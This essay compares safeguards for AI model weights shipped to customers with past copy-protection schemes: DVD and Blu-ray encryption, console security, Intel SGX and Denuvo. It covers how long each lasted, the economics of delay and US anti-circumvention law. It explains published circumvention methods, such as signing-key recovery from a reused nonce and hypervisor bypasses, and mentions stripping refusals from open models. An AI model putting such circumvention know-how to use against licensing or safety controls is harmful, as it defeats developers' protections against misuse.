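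Google, for example, offered Gemini 2.5 Pro for use on customers' own premises. The June 2025 version scores 146.7 on Epoch AI's index. An open model that Alibaba released the following month scores 145.8, a difference well within the margin of error, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026. Someone who took a year to extract Gemini from one of Google's machines would have ended up with a model no better, on this measure, than one they could have downloaded months earlier.

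A protection that lasts two years may therefore be useful for only the first few months, until people can use a comparable open model instead. This is true whether the developer wants to prevent misuse or collect licence fees, because people can remove an open model's refusals within minutes. The useful period can be even shorter for smaller models. Stronger open models were already available when Gemini Nano leaked from Chrome.

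Distillation may shorten the lag further. Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so if Anthropic's accusations are correct, some of what they took from Claude is now in models that anyone can download. Queries to one company's cloud service could therefore make another developer's lock less useful. Better defences against distillation might lengthen the lag, though nobody has measured how much of the open models' progress depends on distillation.

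An average over many tests also hides differences between abilities. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A more specialised ability may have no open substitute. If a manufacturer trains a model on 20 years of its own repair records, an open model with a higher general score still won't be able to explain why a particular pump keeps failing. A competitor that wants this ability has to collect similar records, extract the model or distil it.

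A model trained on patients' records may reveal parts of them to someone who extracts the model, and the release of a better model doesn't make those records less sensitive. A hospital that distributes such a model needs protection that lasts as long as the records are sensitive, which could be the rest of the patients' lives.

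## How long controls on films, consoles and graphics cards lasted

Few AI models have shipped under serious protection, and none for very long, so it is too early to tell from them how long such protection lasts. Since the 1990s, film studios, console makers and chip companies have sold locked products to buyers who own the equipment and may want to break the lock.

The table covers well-known controls that a company shipped to the public in equipment the buyer kept, and whose first public break has a known date. A break means someone showed how an owner could copy the protected material or do something the maker had blocked, even if the method worked only on some units. The table omits Denuvo because it protects each PC game separately and so has many break dates.

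HDCP encrypts the picture on the cable between a player and a screen. Widevine is Google's DRM for streamed video. Its L3 level runs in ordinary software, and its L1 level runs in a TEE. Nvidia's limit roughly halved how fast a graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave more cards for gamers.

| Control | Released | First public break | Time | Weakness | Could the maker repair it? |
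|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVD) | Late 1996 | October 1999 | About 3 years | Exposed player key, weak cipher | No |
| HDCP 1 | 2000 | September 2010 | About 10 years | Related keys, then a published master key | Only with a new version and new equipment |
| AACS on HD DVD | April 2006 | December 2006 | 8 months | Keys readable in a PC's memory | For new discs, until the next key leaked |
| AACS on Blu-ray | June 2006 | January 2007 | 7 months | Keys readable in a PC's memory | For new discs, until the next key leaked |
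| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 (partial), December 2010 (signing key) | 3 to 4 years | Hardware glitch, then a signing mistake | Partly |
| Widevine L3 | 2013 (current design) | June 2016 | About 3 years | Decrypted video readable in Chrome | Yes, by software update |
| Widevine L1 | 2013 (current design) | May 2016, on some phones | About 3 years | Bug in the program inside the TEE | On phones that received the patch |
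| Xbox One | November 2013 | July 2024 (partial), March 2026 (start-up code) | 10 years 8 months, 12 years 4 months | Software bug, then voltage glitches | The bug, but not the start-up code |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | Early 2018 (one old software version), April 2018 (start-up code) | About a year | Bug in permanent start-up code | Only in newly made consoles |
| Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs | 2017 | November 2022 | About 5 years | Out-of-date SGX processors | Only by shutting out paying customers |
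| Nvidia's mining limit | February 2021 | March 2021 | About 3 weeks | Nvidia's own test driver lacked the limit | On later cards, for a time |

The middle value is about three years, but that isn't an estimate for locked products in general, because people mostly remember the controls that failed. Controls that hold rarely make the news until they are broken, and those that nobody attacks get no coverage. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) describes a flaw in the iPhone's start-up code that researchers published in June 2026. For most of the previous six years, the absence of such a flaw had received little coverage. Secret breaks cause the opposite error, because they make controls appear to have lasted longer than they did.

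Some of the long times also overstate how strong the control was. In 2001, researchers showed that anyone who collected the keys from about 40 HDCP devices could calculate the master key for the whole system. The master key did not appear online until 2010, but pirates had little reason to break the encryption on the cable when they could copy the film from the disc.

A single component can outlast the product it protects. *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip* (Leong, 2026) reports that a modder defeated one of the PlayStation 2's last and most secure parts after four years of reverse engineering. Add-on chips had let people play copied PlayStation 2 games since the early 2000s.

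The three-week figure for Nvidia understates how long its mining limit lasted. The limit first failed without being attacked, when Nvidia released a test driver that lacked it and people downloaded the driver before the company withdrew it. On later cards the limit held at least partly until May 2022, when a mining program removed it completely. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit had worked to some extent for most of the time that it mattered.

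### CSS and the leaked player key

The companies behind DVD wanted every disc to play on all licensed players and no others. The Content Scramble System (CSS) used a chain of keys for this. Each licensed player had a player key, and each disc carried 409 copies of its disc key, encrypted for use with different player keys. A player decrypted the copy meant for it, used the disc key to decrypt the title keys, and used those to decrypt the film.

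The designers had planned for leaks. If one player key became public, the studios could leave the matching copy of the disc key off all new discs. The compromised player would then be unable to play new films, but other players would still work.

In 1999 programmers found a player key that the software company Xing had failed to hide properly in its DVD program. That October they released DeCSS, a program that saved decrypted films to a hard disk. The designers had planned for a player key to leak.

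The cipher was the larger problem. CSS keys were only 40 bits long, at a time when the United States restricted exports of stronger encryption. There were about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible keys, which was already too few. In November 1999 Frank Stevenson published several shortcuts. One recovered the disc key from a check value on the disc in about 34 million (2²⁵) steps, which took less than 18 seconds on a home computer of the time.

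With this shortcut, nobody needed a player key to open a disc. Stevenson's attacks also made it possible to calculate all the other player keys, so leaving one of them off new discs would have achieved nothing. The studios couldn't switch to a better cipher without making new films unplayable on every existing player.

CSS lasted about three years, partly because few people could do much with a copied film in 1996. Biddle and colleagues noted that it was broken very soon after better compression, bigger disks and faster connections made sharing video practical. They also counted CSS as a great commercial success, and the DVD business kept growing after CSS was broken.

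### AACS and the keys that kept leaking

The designers of AACS, the Advanced Access Content System, corrected the obvious faults of CSS by using AES with 128-bit keys and a much more flexible way to shut out compromised players. Nobody has broken the cipher. Attackers instead targeted the keys in the memory of PC player programs.

The first public tool appeared at the end of December 2006. According to Engadget's *AACS DRM cracked by BackupHDDVD tool?* (2006), a programmer called muslix64 released a program that decrypted an HD DVD once the user supplied the right key, and included keys for a few films. Less than a month later, Crabtree's *Blu-ray AACS copy protection falls to same hacker as HD DVD!* (2007) reported that the same person had done this for Blu-ray. By then the original forum thread had been read nearly 1.25 million times.

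Each of these title keys decrypted one film. The Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker explained that someone with the necessary skill had to obtain each new disc, extract its key and publish it before anyone else could copy the film. In February 2007 a hobbyist known as arnezami published a processing key, which comes earlier in the chain of keys used to decrypt a disc. Because of a quirk in how the AACS authority had chosen its processing keys, the published key apparently worked on every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market.

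The authority could stop new discs from working with the exposed keys, but doing so immediately would have cut off honest customers who used the same player programs. Instead, according to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), it had the programs' makers issue free updates with new keys. The updates apparently also rearranged the code so that attackers couldn't just repeat their earlier analysis. This took months, and the studios reportedly postponed some releases to wait for it.

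The first discs to block the old keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its product to copy them. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) explains that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blocked all the others. The authority could find and block that key too, but its contracts gave player makers 90 days' notice, and discs take weeks to press and ship. An attacker with several keys could release them one at a time, as each was blocked.

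Princeton CITP identified the attackers' reaction time as the number that decides this contest. If attackers need *a* days to find a new key and the authority needs *b* days to replace it, new discs are secure for a fraction of the time equal to

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The blog guessed that attackers would need about three weeks. If they take 21 days and the authority takes 90, the system is secure 19% of the time. SlySoft's reserve key cut this to zero for that round. Even 19% overstates the protection, because a disc sold during the secure period can be copied once attackers have the next key.

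The authority also had a reason not to block player keys. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), an earlier post on the game theory of blocking keys, considered an attacker who holds a player key but publishes only the title keys of individual films. If the authority blocks the player key, the attacker loses little by publishing it, and anyone can then use it to open all the older discs. The authority therefore has to tolerate some leaks, and a clever attacker will publish just few enough title keys to stay below its limit.

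In later rounds, attackers opened one new version on the day its first disc came out in August 2008, but public keys for some versions from that autumn took about six months to appear. CCC's *Full AACSess*, the summary of a talk at a German hackers' conference, says that people regularly extracted new keys from sources such as software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware.

AACS is the best case for renewable protection because new keys can protect new films, and most of a film's sales come early. A model developer benefits less from renewal, since a new key cannot protect weights that have already leaked.

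### The PlayStation 3's repeated number

A games console mainly has to stop its owner from running unapproved programs, and most consoles do this with digital signatures. The maker signs each program with a private key, and the console checks the signature with a matching public key. The private key never leaves the company, so an attacker could read every byte in the console without finding it. CSS and AACS lacked this advantage because a film player has to contain a secret that decrypts the film.

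Sony lost its private key through a mistake in arithmetic. In the signature method it used, each signature needs a fresh random number *k*. If *d* is the private key, *z* is a number calculated from the program and *r* is a number calculated from *k*, the signature consists of *r* and

*s* = (*z* + *rd*) / *k*

Someone who sees one signature knows *z*, *r* and *s*, but has two unknowns, *k* and *d*, and only one equation. Sony used the same *k* every time. Two signatures then give two equations with the same two unknowns:

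*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁) / *r*

Suppose *k* is 2, *d* is 5 and *r* is 3. A program with *z* = 7 gets the signature (7 + 15) / 2 = 11, and a program with *z* = 1 gets (1 + 15) / 2 = 8. An outsider can find *k* by calculating (7 − 1) / (11 − 8) = 2, and then find *d* by calculating (11 × 2 − 7) / 3 = 5. The real numbers are much larger and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed limit, but the method is the same.

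A group called fail0verflow presented this method at a conference in Berlin in December 2010. Anyone who followed it could then sign programs as if they were Sony, and consoles could not tell the difference. Sony issued new system software with new keys and a list of the older programs it would still accept. That helped on consoles that installed it, but users could return many older consoles to software that accepted the exposed key.

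The PlayStation 3 had lasted three years before the first partial break and four before this one. The group argued that it lasted this long less because of its security than because Sony let owners install Linux, which gave skilled hobbyists what they wanted. Sony left that option out of a new model in 2009 and removed it from the older ones in 2010.

An AI developer can use signatures to ensure a device runs only approved inference software. If it signs correctly, a customer who takes the device apart won't find the signing key. But the software still has to decrypt the weights, so signatures protect the use controls better than they protect the model.

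### Ultra HD Blu-ray and Intel's SGX

The closest precedent for putting a model in a TEE on a customer's machine is Ultra HD Blu-ray playback on PCs. After the experience with AACS, the authority wanted to keep the new keys out of ordinary memory. According to CCC, it kept the AACS 2 specification secret, and the only lawful way to play the discs on a PC was CyberLink's PowerDVD, running on Windows 10 with a 7th- to 10th-generation Intel processor. Decryption took place inside SGX.

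Researchers kept finding flaws in SGX. Intel could fix many of them, but often only through an update to the PC's BIOS, the software that starts the machine. After major flaws became public, manufacturers took between 37 and 329 days to release these updates. Customers then had to install them, which few people who want to watch a film know how to do.

Attestation shows a company whether a processor is up to date, so CyberLink could have refused outdated ones, but it accepted them. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a website by the researchers who investigated this, explains that requiring the updates was impractical. The researchers ran PowerDVD on an outdated PC and extracted its attestation keys. Most of the flaws published over the years could still be exploited against PowerDVD, so they didn't need a new attack.

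Copies of some Ultra HD discs had already been circulating since 2017, and it isn't clear whether the people who made them had attacked SGX. The five years in the table apply to PowerDVD's use of SGX, not to the films.

By then Intel was phasing SGX out of home computers. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* dates SGX to 2015, the same year as Ultra HD Blu-ray. Intel dropped it from Core processors starting with the 11th generation, and confirms on its support page that these processors can't play the discs. The FPS Review reported that CyberLink told customers to keep their older processors and avoid some updates.

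A developer that releases weights to a TEE faces CyberLink's choice whenever someone finds a flaw in the TEE. It can refuse every machine without the latest update and lose the use of those customers' hardware for weeks or months, or it can keep accepting those machines and hope nobody exploits the flaw. Business customers with technical staff can probably update faster than film viewers, so requiring the update is more realistic for them. It would be much harder to enforce on people's laptops.

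### Why the Xbox One lasted

Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's security in March 2026, 12 years and four months after the console's release in November 2013. He demonstrated the attack at RE//verse, a conference on reverse engineering, and TechSpot called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware-level defences. The attack applies to the original 2013 model, according to Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026). In 2024 another researcher had published a software exploit that let owners run their own programs in part of the system, but it didn't unlock the games, and Microsoft fixed the flaw with an update.

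Gaasedelen attacked the boot ROM, the code that runs first and checks everything that loads after it. He briefly dropped the voltage at two exact moments, which made the processor skip a protection and then run data he controlled. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes that he couldn't see what the chip was doing and had to develop new tools to find out. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that finding the right timing took between about 100,000 and several million restarts. Microsoft can't repair the consoles it has sold, because the boot ROM is part of the silicon.

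Good engineering explains some of this record. The Switch came out more than three years later, but it had a bug in its permanent start-up code and was hacked in about a year. Microsoft also gave people less reason to attack the Xbox One. Windows Central points out that the official Developer Mode already let owners run programs such as emulators for older consoles, so parts of the community saw a hack as unnecessary. Many Xbox One games also came out on PC, where pirates could copy them more easily.

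Controls on consoles may not last as long in future. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported in October that someone had jailbroken the Switch 2, then 16 months old, with help from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The jailbreak still has limitations, and ordinary owners can't do it with one click. One case can't show that AI shortened the time, since the original Switch was jailbroken slightly faster without it.

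### One copy for everyone

The best-known argument that such controls must fail is still the paper Biddle and colleagues presented at a workshop on DRM in November 2002. They called the networks through which people share copied files "the darknet". They assumed that some users of any widely distributed product will be able to get it in a form they can copy, that users will copy things if they can and if the things interest them, and that fast connections link the users.

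If all this is true, it doesn't matter that most customers can't break the protection, because one person who can will supply the rest. Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and argued that as long as people can share files, copy protection has to be perfect, which it has little hope of being.

The paper's argument is more qualified than this summary, because it makes the effect of protection depend on how easily copies spread. Even the most sophisticated DRM would be useless if everyone could get any file instantly, but a weak system would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break it. Actual file sharing falls between these extremes and has moved closer to the first since 2002.

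The history of CSS and AACS fits the argument well. The Xbox One is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because a copied console game is of little use without a machine that will run it. Each owner has to unlock her own console, so one person's success doesn't automatically let everyone else play copied games. Biddle and colleagues partly anticipated this. They thought it was easier to tie a program to a particular machine than to protect a film or song, because the program only has to resist tampering, while protecting a film or song also requires keeping a secret. They added that attackers had so far broken every such program.

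A shipped model needs both kinds of protection, because its output filter restricts use, like a console's ban on unapproved games, and its weights can be copied, like a film. The console record gives some hope that use controls will hold on sealed devices, but the film record is the better guide to what happens once someone extracts the weights.

### Where models differ from films

A film has to appear on a screen, where anyone with a camera or a recording device can capture everything of value in it. HDCP is meant to protect the last stretch of cable before the screen, but it can't protect the light that leaves it. A model's weights, by contrast, never have to leave the processor.

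A model's size is less of a barrier to downloading it than it might seem. In 2002 most file sharers still used 56-kilobit modems, and Biddle and colleagues thought only very determined users would download films. A 700 MB film takes about 28 hours to download at that speed. A one-terabyte model takes about 22 hours on a 100-megabit connection, which many homes now have.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle to running such a model than to playing a copied film, which any cheap laptop can do. But not every user of a stolen model needs a copy. One group with enough GPUs can remove the restrictions and let strangers query the altered model through a website, which needs hardly any bandwidth because it only sends text. This makes the sharing network described in the 2002 paper almost unnecessary.

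Such a website, however, depends on a server for the stolen model, which is a single target. Napster had the same weakness, according to the paper's history of music sharing. It left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index, so the courts could act against the company that ran it. Closing the server achieves much less if the operator has also posted the weights.

The argument also assumes a mass market. Biddle and colleagues were writing about products that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and expressly excluded military and industrial secrets. They expected companies to be less of a problem than consumers, because companies mostly try to stay within the law and police their own networks. A model that a developer licenses to 20 hospitals is closer to an industrial secret than to a film.

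With so few customers, the developer could also fingerprint each copy by giving each customer slightly different weights, so that a leaked file would point to its source. Biddle and colleagues warned that people with several copies can combine them to damage the mark, for example by averaging, and that making individual copies is expensive in mass distribution. Both problems are less serious with 20 known customers than with a million strangers, but a thief might also damage the mark by fine-tuning the model.

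An obscure model will also attract fewer attackers. A forum thread about copying HD DVDs got more than a million views, and a model that predicts pump failures will never attract that much interest. But a competitor in the pump business still has a strong reason to attack it.

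## Denuvo, a protection whose survival has been measured

Denuvo protects PC games one at a time, so it provides many dates for when protection failed, while a console or disc format provides only one or two. Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, has revised it repeatedly since it first appeared with the football game *FIFA 15* in 2014, and crackers have attacked each version. Denuvo also resembles what an AI developer could build around its inference software, because it runs as an ordinary program on an ordinary PC.

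### One licence, hundreds of checks

When a player first starts a protected game, the game contacts Denuvo's server and receives a token, a small licence file based on that computer's components. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End?* explains that the game then runs locally, while checks inside it continue in the background. Copying the game and its token to another PC doesn't work because the components differ.

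Nvidia's RTX Voice had one check in its installer, and skipping it was enough to bypass the restriction. Denuvo scatters hundreds of checks through the game's code, in varying places. Antipov, in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать*, describes how these checks depend on one another and sit among false branches, so a cracker who understands one mechanism still has to deal with the others. Denuvo also translates parts of the game into instructions for an invented processor and adds a program that imitates it. A cracker's usual tools can't read the translated parts until someone has worked out how that processor behaves.

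Removing Denuvo from a game takes a lot of work. In autumn 2026, the cracking group RUNE released a version of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* without the protection. According to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands*, RUNE removed 200 of Denuvo's virtual processors, 34 functions disguised by a similar product called VMProtect, 261 other obfuscated functions and 25,000 function relocations. The main program file shrank from 496 MB to 102 MB, so the protection had apparently made up almost four-fifths of it.

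Cracking a game could take months because the cracker has to remove all this and leave the game working. The cracker also has to repeat much of the work for the next game. By the measures used for other products, cracking one game was not a class break of Denuvo, although anyone could then download that game.

### From a month to a day and back

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes Denuvo's record in broad phases.

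| Period | How long the protection typically held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| Version of about 2016 | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Often less than a day |
| 2018 to 2019 | Weeks or months, until a full crack in 2019 |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked |
| Early 2026 | Hours against a bypass, about a month against a full crack |

In October 2017, Schneier called Denuvo probably the best DRM system for games and noted that crackers regularly broke it within a day (*Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*). He expected a new version to hold out longer, and it did. A protection that seems defeated can recover if its maker can update it and has new products to use it on.

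Denuvo's long hold after 2020 may be due as much to a shortage of attackers as to the strength of the protection. Apparently only two people were working on cracking it in those years, first Empress and then voices38, as they are known. Tom's Hardware points out that the work takes skill, stubbornness and free time, and that few people with all of these will do it for nothing. AI assistance may make such people more common.

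Survival times also leave out people who got a game without cracking it. Outlook Respawn describes groups on Discord and Telegram whose members shared login details for legitimate copies, or remotely activated a stranger's copy, which the stranger then played to the end in offline mode. Nobody had to break Denuvo's code, because the server had issued a genuine licence.

### False answers from beneath Windows

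In December 2025 a group called MKDev released a demonstration that got *Persona 5 Royal* running without removing Denuvo. It used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system.

A processor gives different programs different levels of privilege. Games run at a level called ring 3, and the core of Windows runs at ring 0. A hypervisor runs below both, at a level engineers call ring −1. It normally runs several virtual computers on one machine, and to do this, it can intercept certain requests to the processor and answer them itself.

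Denuvo's checks depend on such requests. Suppose a licence belongs to a computer with the identifier 71, and a pirate's computer has the identifier 48. If 300 checks request the identifier, a traditional cracker has to find and disable all 300. The hypervisor instead changes the answer from 48 to 71, and all the checks run correctly and pass, so it no longer matters much how many there are or where they are hidden.

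Others soon applied the method to new games. Tom's Hardware reported that a bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* took one hour, and that pirates were sharing *Crimson Desert* on the day it came out. Capcom's *Pragmata* was bypassed two days before its release, according to Outlook Respawn. TechSpot reported that a group called DenuvOwO was publishing tens of new bypasses a day. This was much closer to a class break than anything before it, because one technique, with adjustments, worked on many games.

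To use the bypass, however, the player must take a serious risk by switching off two Windows protections. One is Windows' own hypervisor, which protects the core of the system from malicious software and must be off for the bypass to work. The other normally blocks drivers (programs with deep access to the machine) that lack an approved signature, and the bypass's driver has none. Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, told TorrentFreak that switching these protections off exposes the computer to ransomware and to malware that hides beneath the operating system.

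Irdeto has an interest in saying so, but the pirates agreed. An administrator of the forum where many bypasses appeared warned that a flaw in the hypervisor could give someone complete and undetectable access to the machine. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for easier download, at first refused to handle the bypasses, but changed position after their developers removed the need to turn off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer. TorrentFreak knew of no major incident linked to the bypasses when it reported on them that spring.

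A local AI product that identifies its machine without a signed attestation would fail in the same way. The bypass would let someone run the inference software on an unlicensed computer, but an output filter would still work because the program itself is unchanged. A hypervisor could also copy the decrypted weights from ordinary memory.

### Full cracks by voices38

Unlike the hypervisor method, the cracks by voices38 change the game's code so that the protection no longer works. The player needs no special driver and can leave Windows' security on. FitGirl labelled the bypassed games clearly and promised to replace them with full cracks when those became available.

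TechSpot reported that, according to voices38, cracking a modern game such as *Doom: The Dark Ages* was still complex and time-consuming. The full crack of *Resident Evil Requiem* took just over a month, compared with an hour for the bypass. Which of these survival times matters to the publisher depends on how many pirates will turn off their computer's defences to use the bypass, and nobody has published a reliable count.

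### The state of Denuvo in April 2026 and after

Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reported that by late April 2026, pirates could get every known Denuvo game through a crack or a bypass, except for a small group of virtual-reality titles. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* limited the claim to single-player games. About a week later, PCGamesN's *Things go from bad to worse for Denuvo* reported that the virtual-reality titles had been cracked or bypassed too. All three reports relied on the pirates' own announcements and on a list kept by the online community CrackWatch. Bypasses accounted for far more of the games than cracks did.

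Irdeto had already told TorrentFreak that it was preparing new versions for the affected games and that these wouldn't run at ring −1 or deeper in Windows. A game can still look for a hypervisor without running at that level, by requesting identifying details from the processor or by timing the reply, which tends to take longer when the request is intercepted. KiriGiri, who releases bypasses, argued that Denuvo would never detect the hypervisor properly because the hypervisor runs below Windows. That may be too confident. TechSpot reported that the *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection* took a few days to bypass instead of a few hours, apparently because its version of Denuvo was a bit harder to get past.

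Another response was to make licences expire. In late April, VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* relayed reports that *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns* now used a token that lasted 14 days. After that, the game wouldn't start until it had received a new token from Denuvo's server. According to the reports, this requirement made the check impossible to bypass.

Someone claiming to represent DenuvOwO soon disagreed, saying that the group had already updated its versions so that an old token still appeared to be in date, according to *Denuvo, 2K Games Add 14-Day Online Check-Ins To Counter Piracy*. No one has independently tested either side's claim, but the pirate's is plausible. A pirate can't forge a new token without the server's key, but doesn't need a new one if the game accepts the old one indefinitely. An offline program has to get the date from the computer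 it runs on, which the owner controls.

The same weakness would affect an AI model with a licence that expires every month. The developer could put the clock in protected hardware, or have the program contact the server every time it starts. The second method makes every customer depend on that server. *Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2023) cites a case in which buyers of *Batman: Arkham Knight* couldn't play because their games couldn't reach Denuvo's authentication server. FitGirl suggested that Irdeto might move to daily checks, but thought pirates might bypass those too.

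Full cracks became faster during the year. In early September, Sobiraj (2026) reported in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* that voices38 had released five cracks at once after a 21-day pause, and judged that his tools had become highly effective. That month Irdeto took legal action over his cracks of 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026), and DenuvOwO reportedly disbanded. But voices38 then cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its PC release, eTeknix reported in *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. Tom's Hardware expected others to reproduce DenuvOwO's method fairly easily because it relied on common open-source tools.

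### What a delay is worth to a publisher

Publishers pay Irdeto, which doesn't promise permanent protection, to keep a game safe during its first weeks, when it sells best. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what those weeks are worth by studying 86 games with Denuvo released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Publishers rarely disclose sales, so Volckmann estimated them. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he combined the number of new Steam user reviews with the average number of active players, using the latter only for single-player games. He could then see how quickly a game's sales fell and whether they fell faster after a crack appeared.

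A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could mislead if, for example, pirates always attacked the most popular games first. Volckmann looked for features that predicted an early crack and found none. Neither price nor user ratings made a difference, according to heise online's *Games*. Among games that interested pirates at all, the timing looked random, according to TechSpot. Volckmann therefore treated the timing of cracks as a natural experiment, in which it is a matter of chance which games lose their protection early.

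He found that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue. A crack after six weeks cost 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After 12 weeks the loss was negligible, because most games earned very little by then. Across the sample, Denuvo protected a mean of 15% and a median of 20% of revenue, according to HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money*.

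Suppose a game would earn $40 million if nobody cracked it.

| When the crack appears | Share of revenue lost | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 20% | $8 million |
| After six weeks | 5% | $2 million |
| After 12 weeks | About 0% | About $0 |

The first six weeks of protection are worth $6 million to the publisher, the next six are worth $2 million, and another two years would add almost nothing. Outlook Respawn cites leaked documents and industry estimates that put Denuvo's price at roughly $25,000 a month for each game, plus fees linked to activations or sales. Three months would cost $75,000 before those fees, so buying Denuvo makes sense for this game even if the protection has only a modest chance of holding. For a game that would earn $300,000, Denuvo could save at most $60,000, so the publisher would lose money by buying it.

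Volckmann saw little justification for keeping Denuvo after three months, and many publishers remove it some time after release. A protection that fails in the fourth month has still served its purpose, so Denuvo succeeded commercially even in years when crackers eventually broke some of the games it protected.

These estimates rely on reviews and player counts, which are imperfect substitutes for sales. The sample also ends three years before the hypervisor bypasses, so the estimates cover only cracks that anyone could download and run. A bypass that requires the player to turn off Windows' security probably costs the publisher less than a full crack released on the same day, but the study can't be used to estimate how much less.

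### When the harm doesn't fade

Delaying a crack protects so much of a game's revenue because most people who want a new game buy it soon after release. An AI developer that sells licences may benefit in the same way if its customers move quickly to each new model. A developer that wants to prevent dangerous use usually doesn't, because a criminal who gets an unrestricted model in the thirtieth week after release can do as much damage with it as one who got it in the first.

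Suppose misuse of an unrestricted model would cause the same amount of harm every week, until an equally capable open-weight model is available and restricting this one no longer matters. If that takes *T* weeks and the protection lasts *d* weeks, with *d* no greater than *T*, the share of the harm it prevents is

*d* / *T*

Open models may be about eight months, or 35 weeks, behind the best closed ones. If so, six weeks of protection would prevent 17% of the harm, and 12 weeks would prevent 34%. The game publisher avoids 75% of its possible loss with six weeks of protection and almost 100% with 12. If a specialised model had no open rival for two years, 12 weeks of protection would prevent only about 12% of the harm.

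In this example, each week of protection is worth as much as the one before, so the developer never reaches a point like a game's twelfth week, when it could stop caring whether the protection holds. The protection has to last until the open model arrives. Judging by Denuvo's record, protection lasting that long would have been realistic for many games between 2020 and 2025, but not in 2017 or 2026.

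The example assumes that nobody uses the delay to prepare. If the danger is that a model can find flaws in widely used software, the developer could first give the model to the people who maintain that software. Attackers couldn't later use the flaws that the maintainers had fixed, so the harm would shrink with time and even a short delay could prevent much of it. This works less well where the defence takes years to build, or where no practical defence exists, as with fraud aimed at people who will never hear a warning.

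The number of people who get through also matters differently for an AI model. A game publisher loses money in proportion to the number of players who stop paying, so it benefits from anything that makes piracy unpleasant. Even after the hypervisor bypass, it kept the customers who didn't want to risk their computers. But someone planning a serious attack with an AI model could run such a bypass on a spare machine with nothing on it worth stealing.

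## What law and contracts add, and what restrictions cost lawful users

If someone breaks a company's software lock, the company can still go to court. In the United States, it can sometimes sue that person even if nobody copied what the lock protected.

### Bans on breaking locks and on supplying the tools

Congress added Section 1201 to the US copyright act in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to "a work protected under this title" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). It also forbids making, importing, offering or providing technology whose main purpose is circumvention (*Copyright Law of the United States*). A hobbyist who decrypts a film at home falls under the first ban, and if she posts a program that lets others do the same, she falls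 under the second as well.

Circumventing includes decrypting a work, or bypassing or disabling its protection, without the copyright owner's permission. A measure controls access effectively if people normally need a key, a password or some other authorised process to reach the work. The measure doesn't have to be strong, and US courts applied the law to CSS, the encryption used on DVDs, even though a home computer could break it in seconds.

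The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard points out that these violations are separate from copyright infringement, which the plaintiff doesn't have to prove. Courts disagree about whether a violation must still have some connection to infringement. In 2004 a federal appeals court refused to apply section 1201 to a universal garage door remote because using it had no reasonable connection to infringement. In 2010 the appeals court that covers California rejected that requirement in a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically.

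Decrypting a protected model file fits the definition of circumvention, provided the weights count as a protected work. Obtaining the decryption key with a forged attestation probably does too. A thief's defence that the signing key was genuine might fail. In 2004 a federal court in California rejected a similar defence from the maker of a DVD copying program that used genuine CSS keys without permission.

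### Who, if anyone, is the author of the weights?

The phrase "a work protected under this title" causes the difficulty for AI developers. Games and films are plainly copyrighted works, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) noted that the copyright status of generative AI models "has not been conclusively determined", and the question is still open.

The argument against copyright in model weights is that no person writes them. In a 1991 case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright and that a work needs at least a little creativity. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that the author must be human. A developer may spend tens of millions of dollars on training, but a program calculates each weight. Repeating the training with the examples in a different random order produces different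 weights that work about as well, and no person has chosen one set over the other for what it expresses.

The argument for copyright in model weights starts with the statute, which defines a computer program as a set of instructions used directly or indirectly in a computer to bring about a certain result. Weights arguably fit this definition. People also make many choices that shape the weights, such as which texts to include and which answers to reward. Copyright covers machine code even though a compiler generates it automatically from a programmer's source code.

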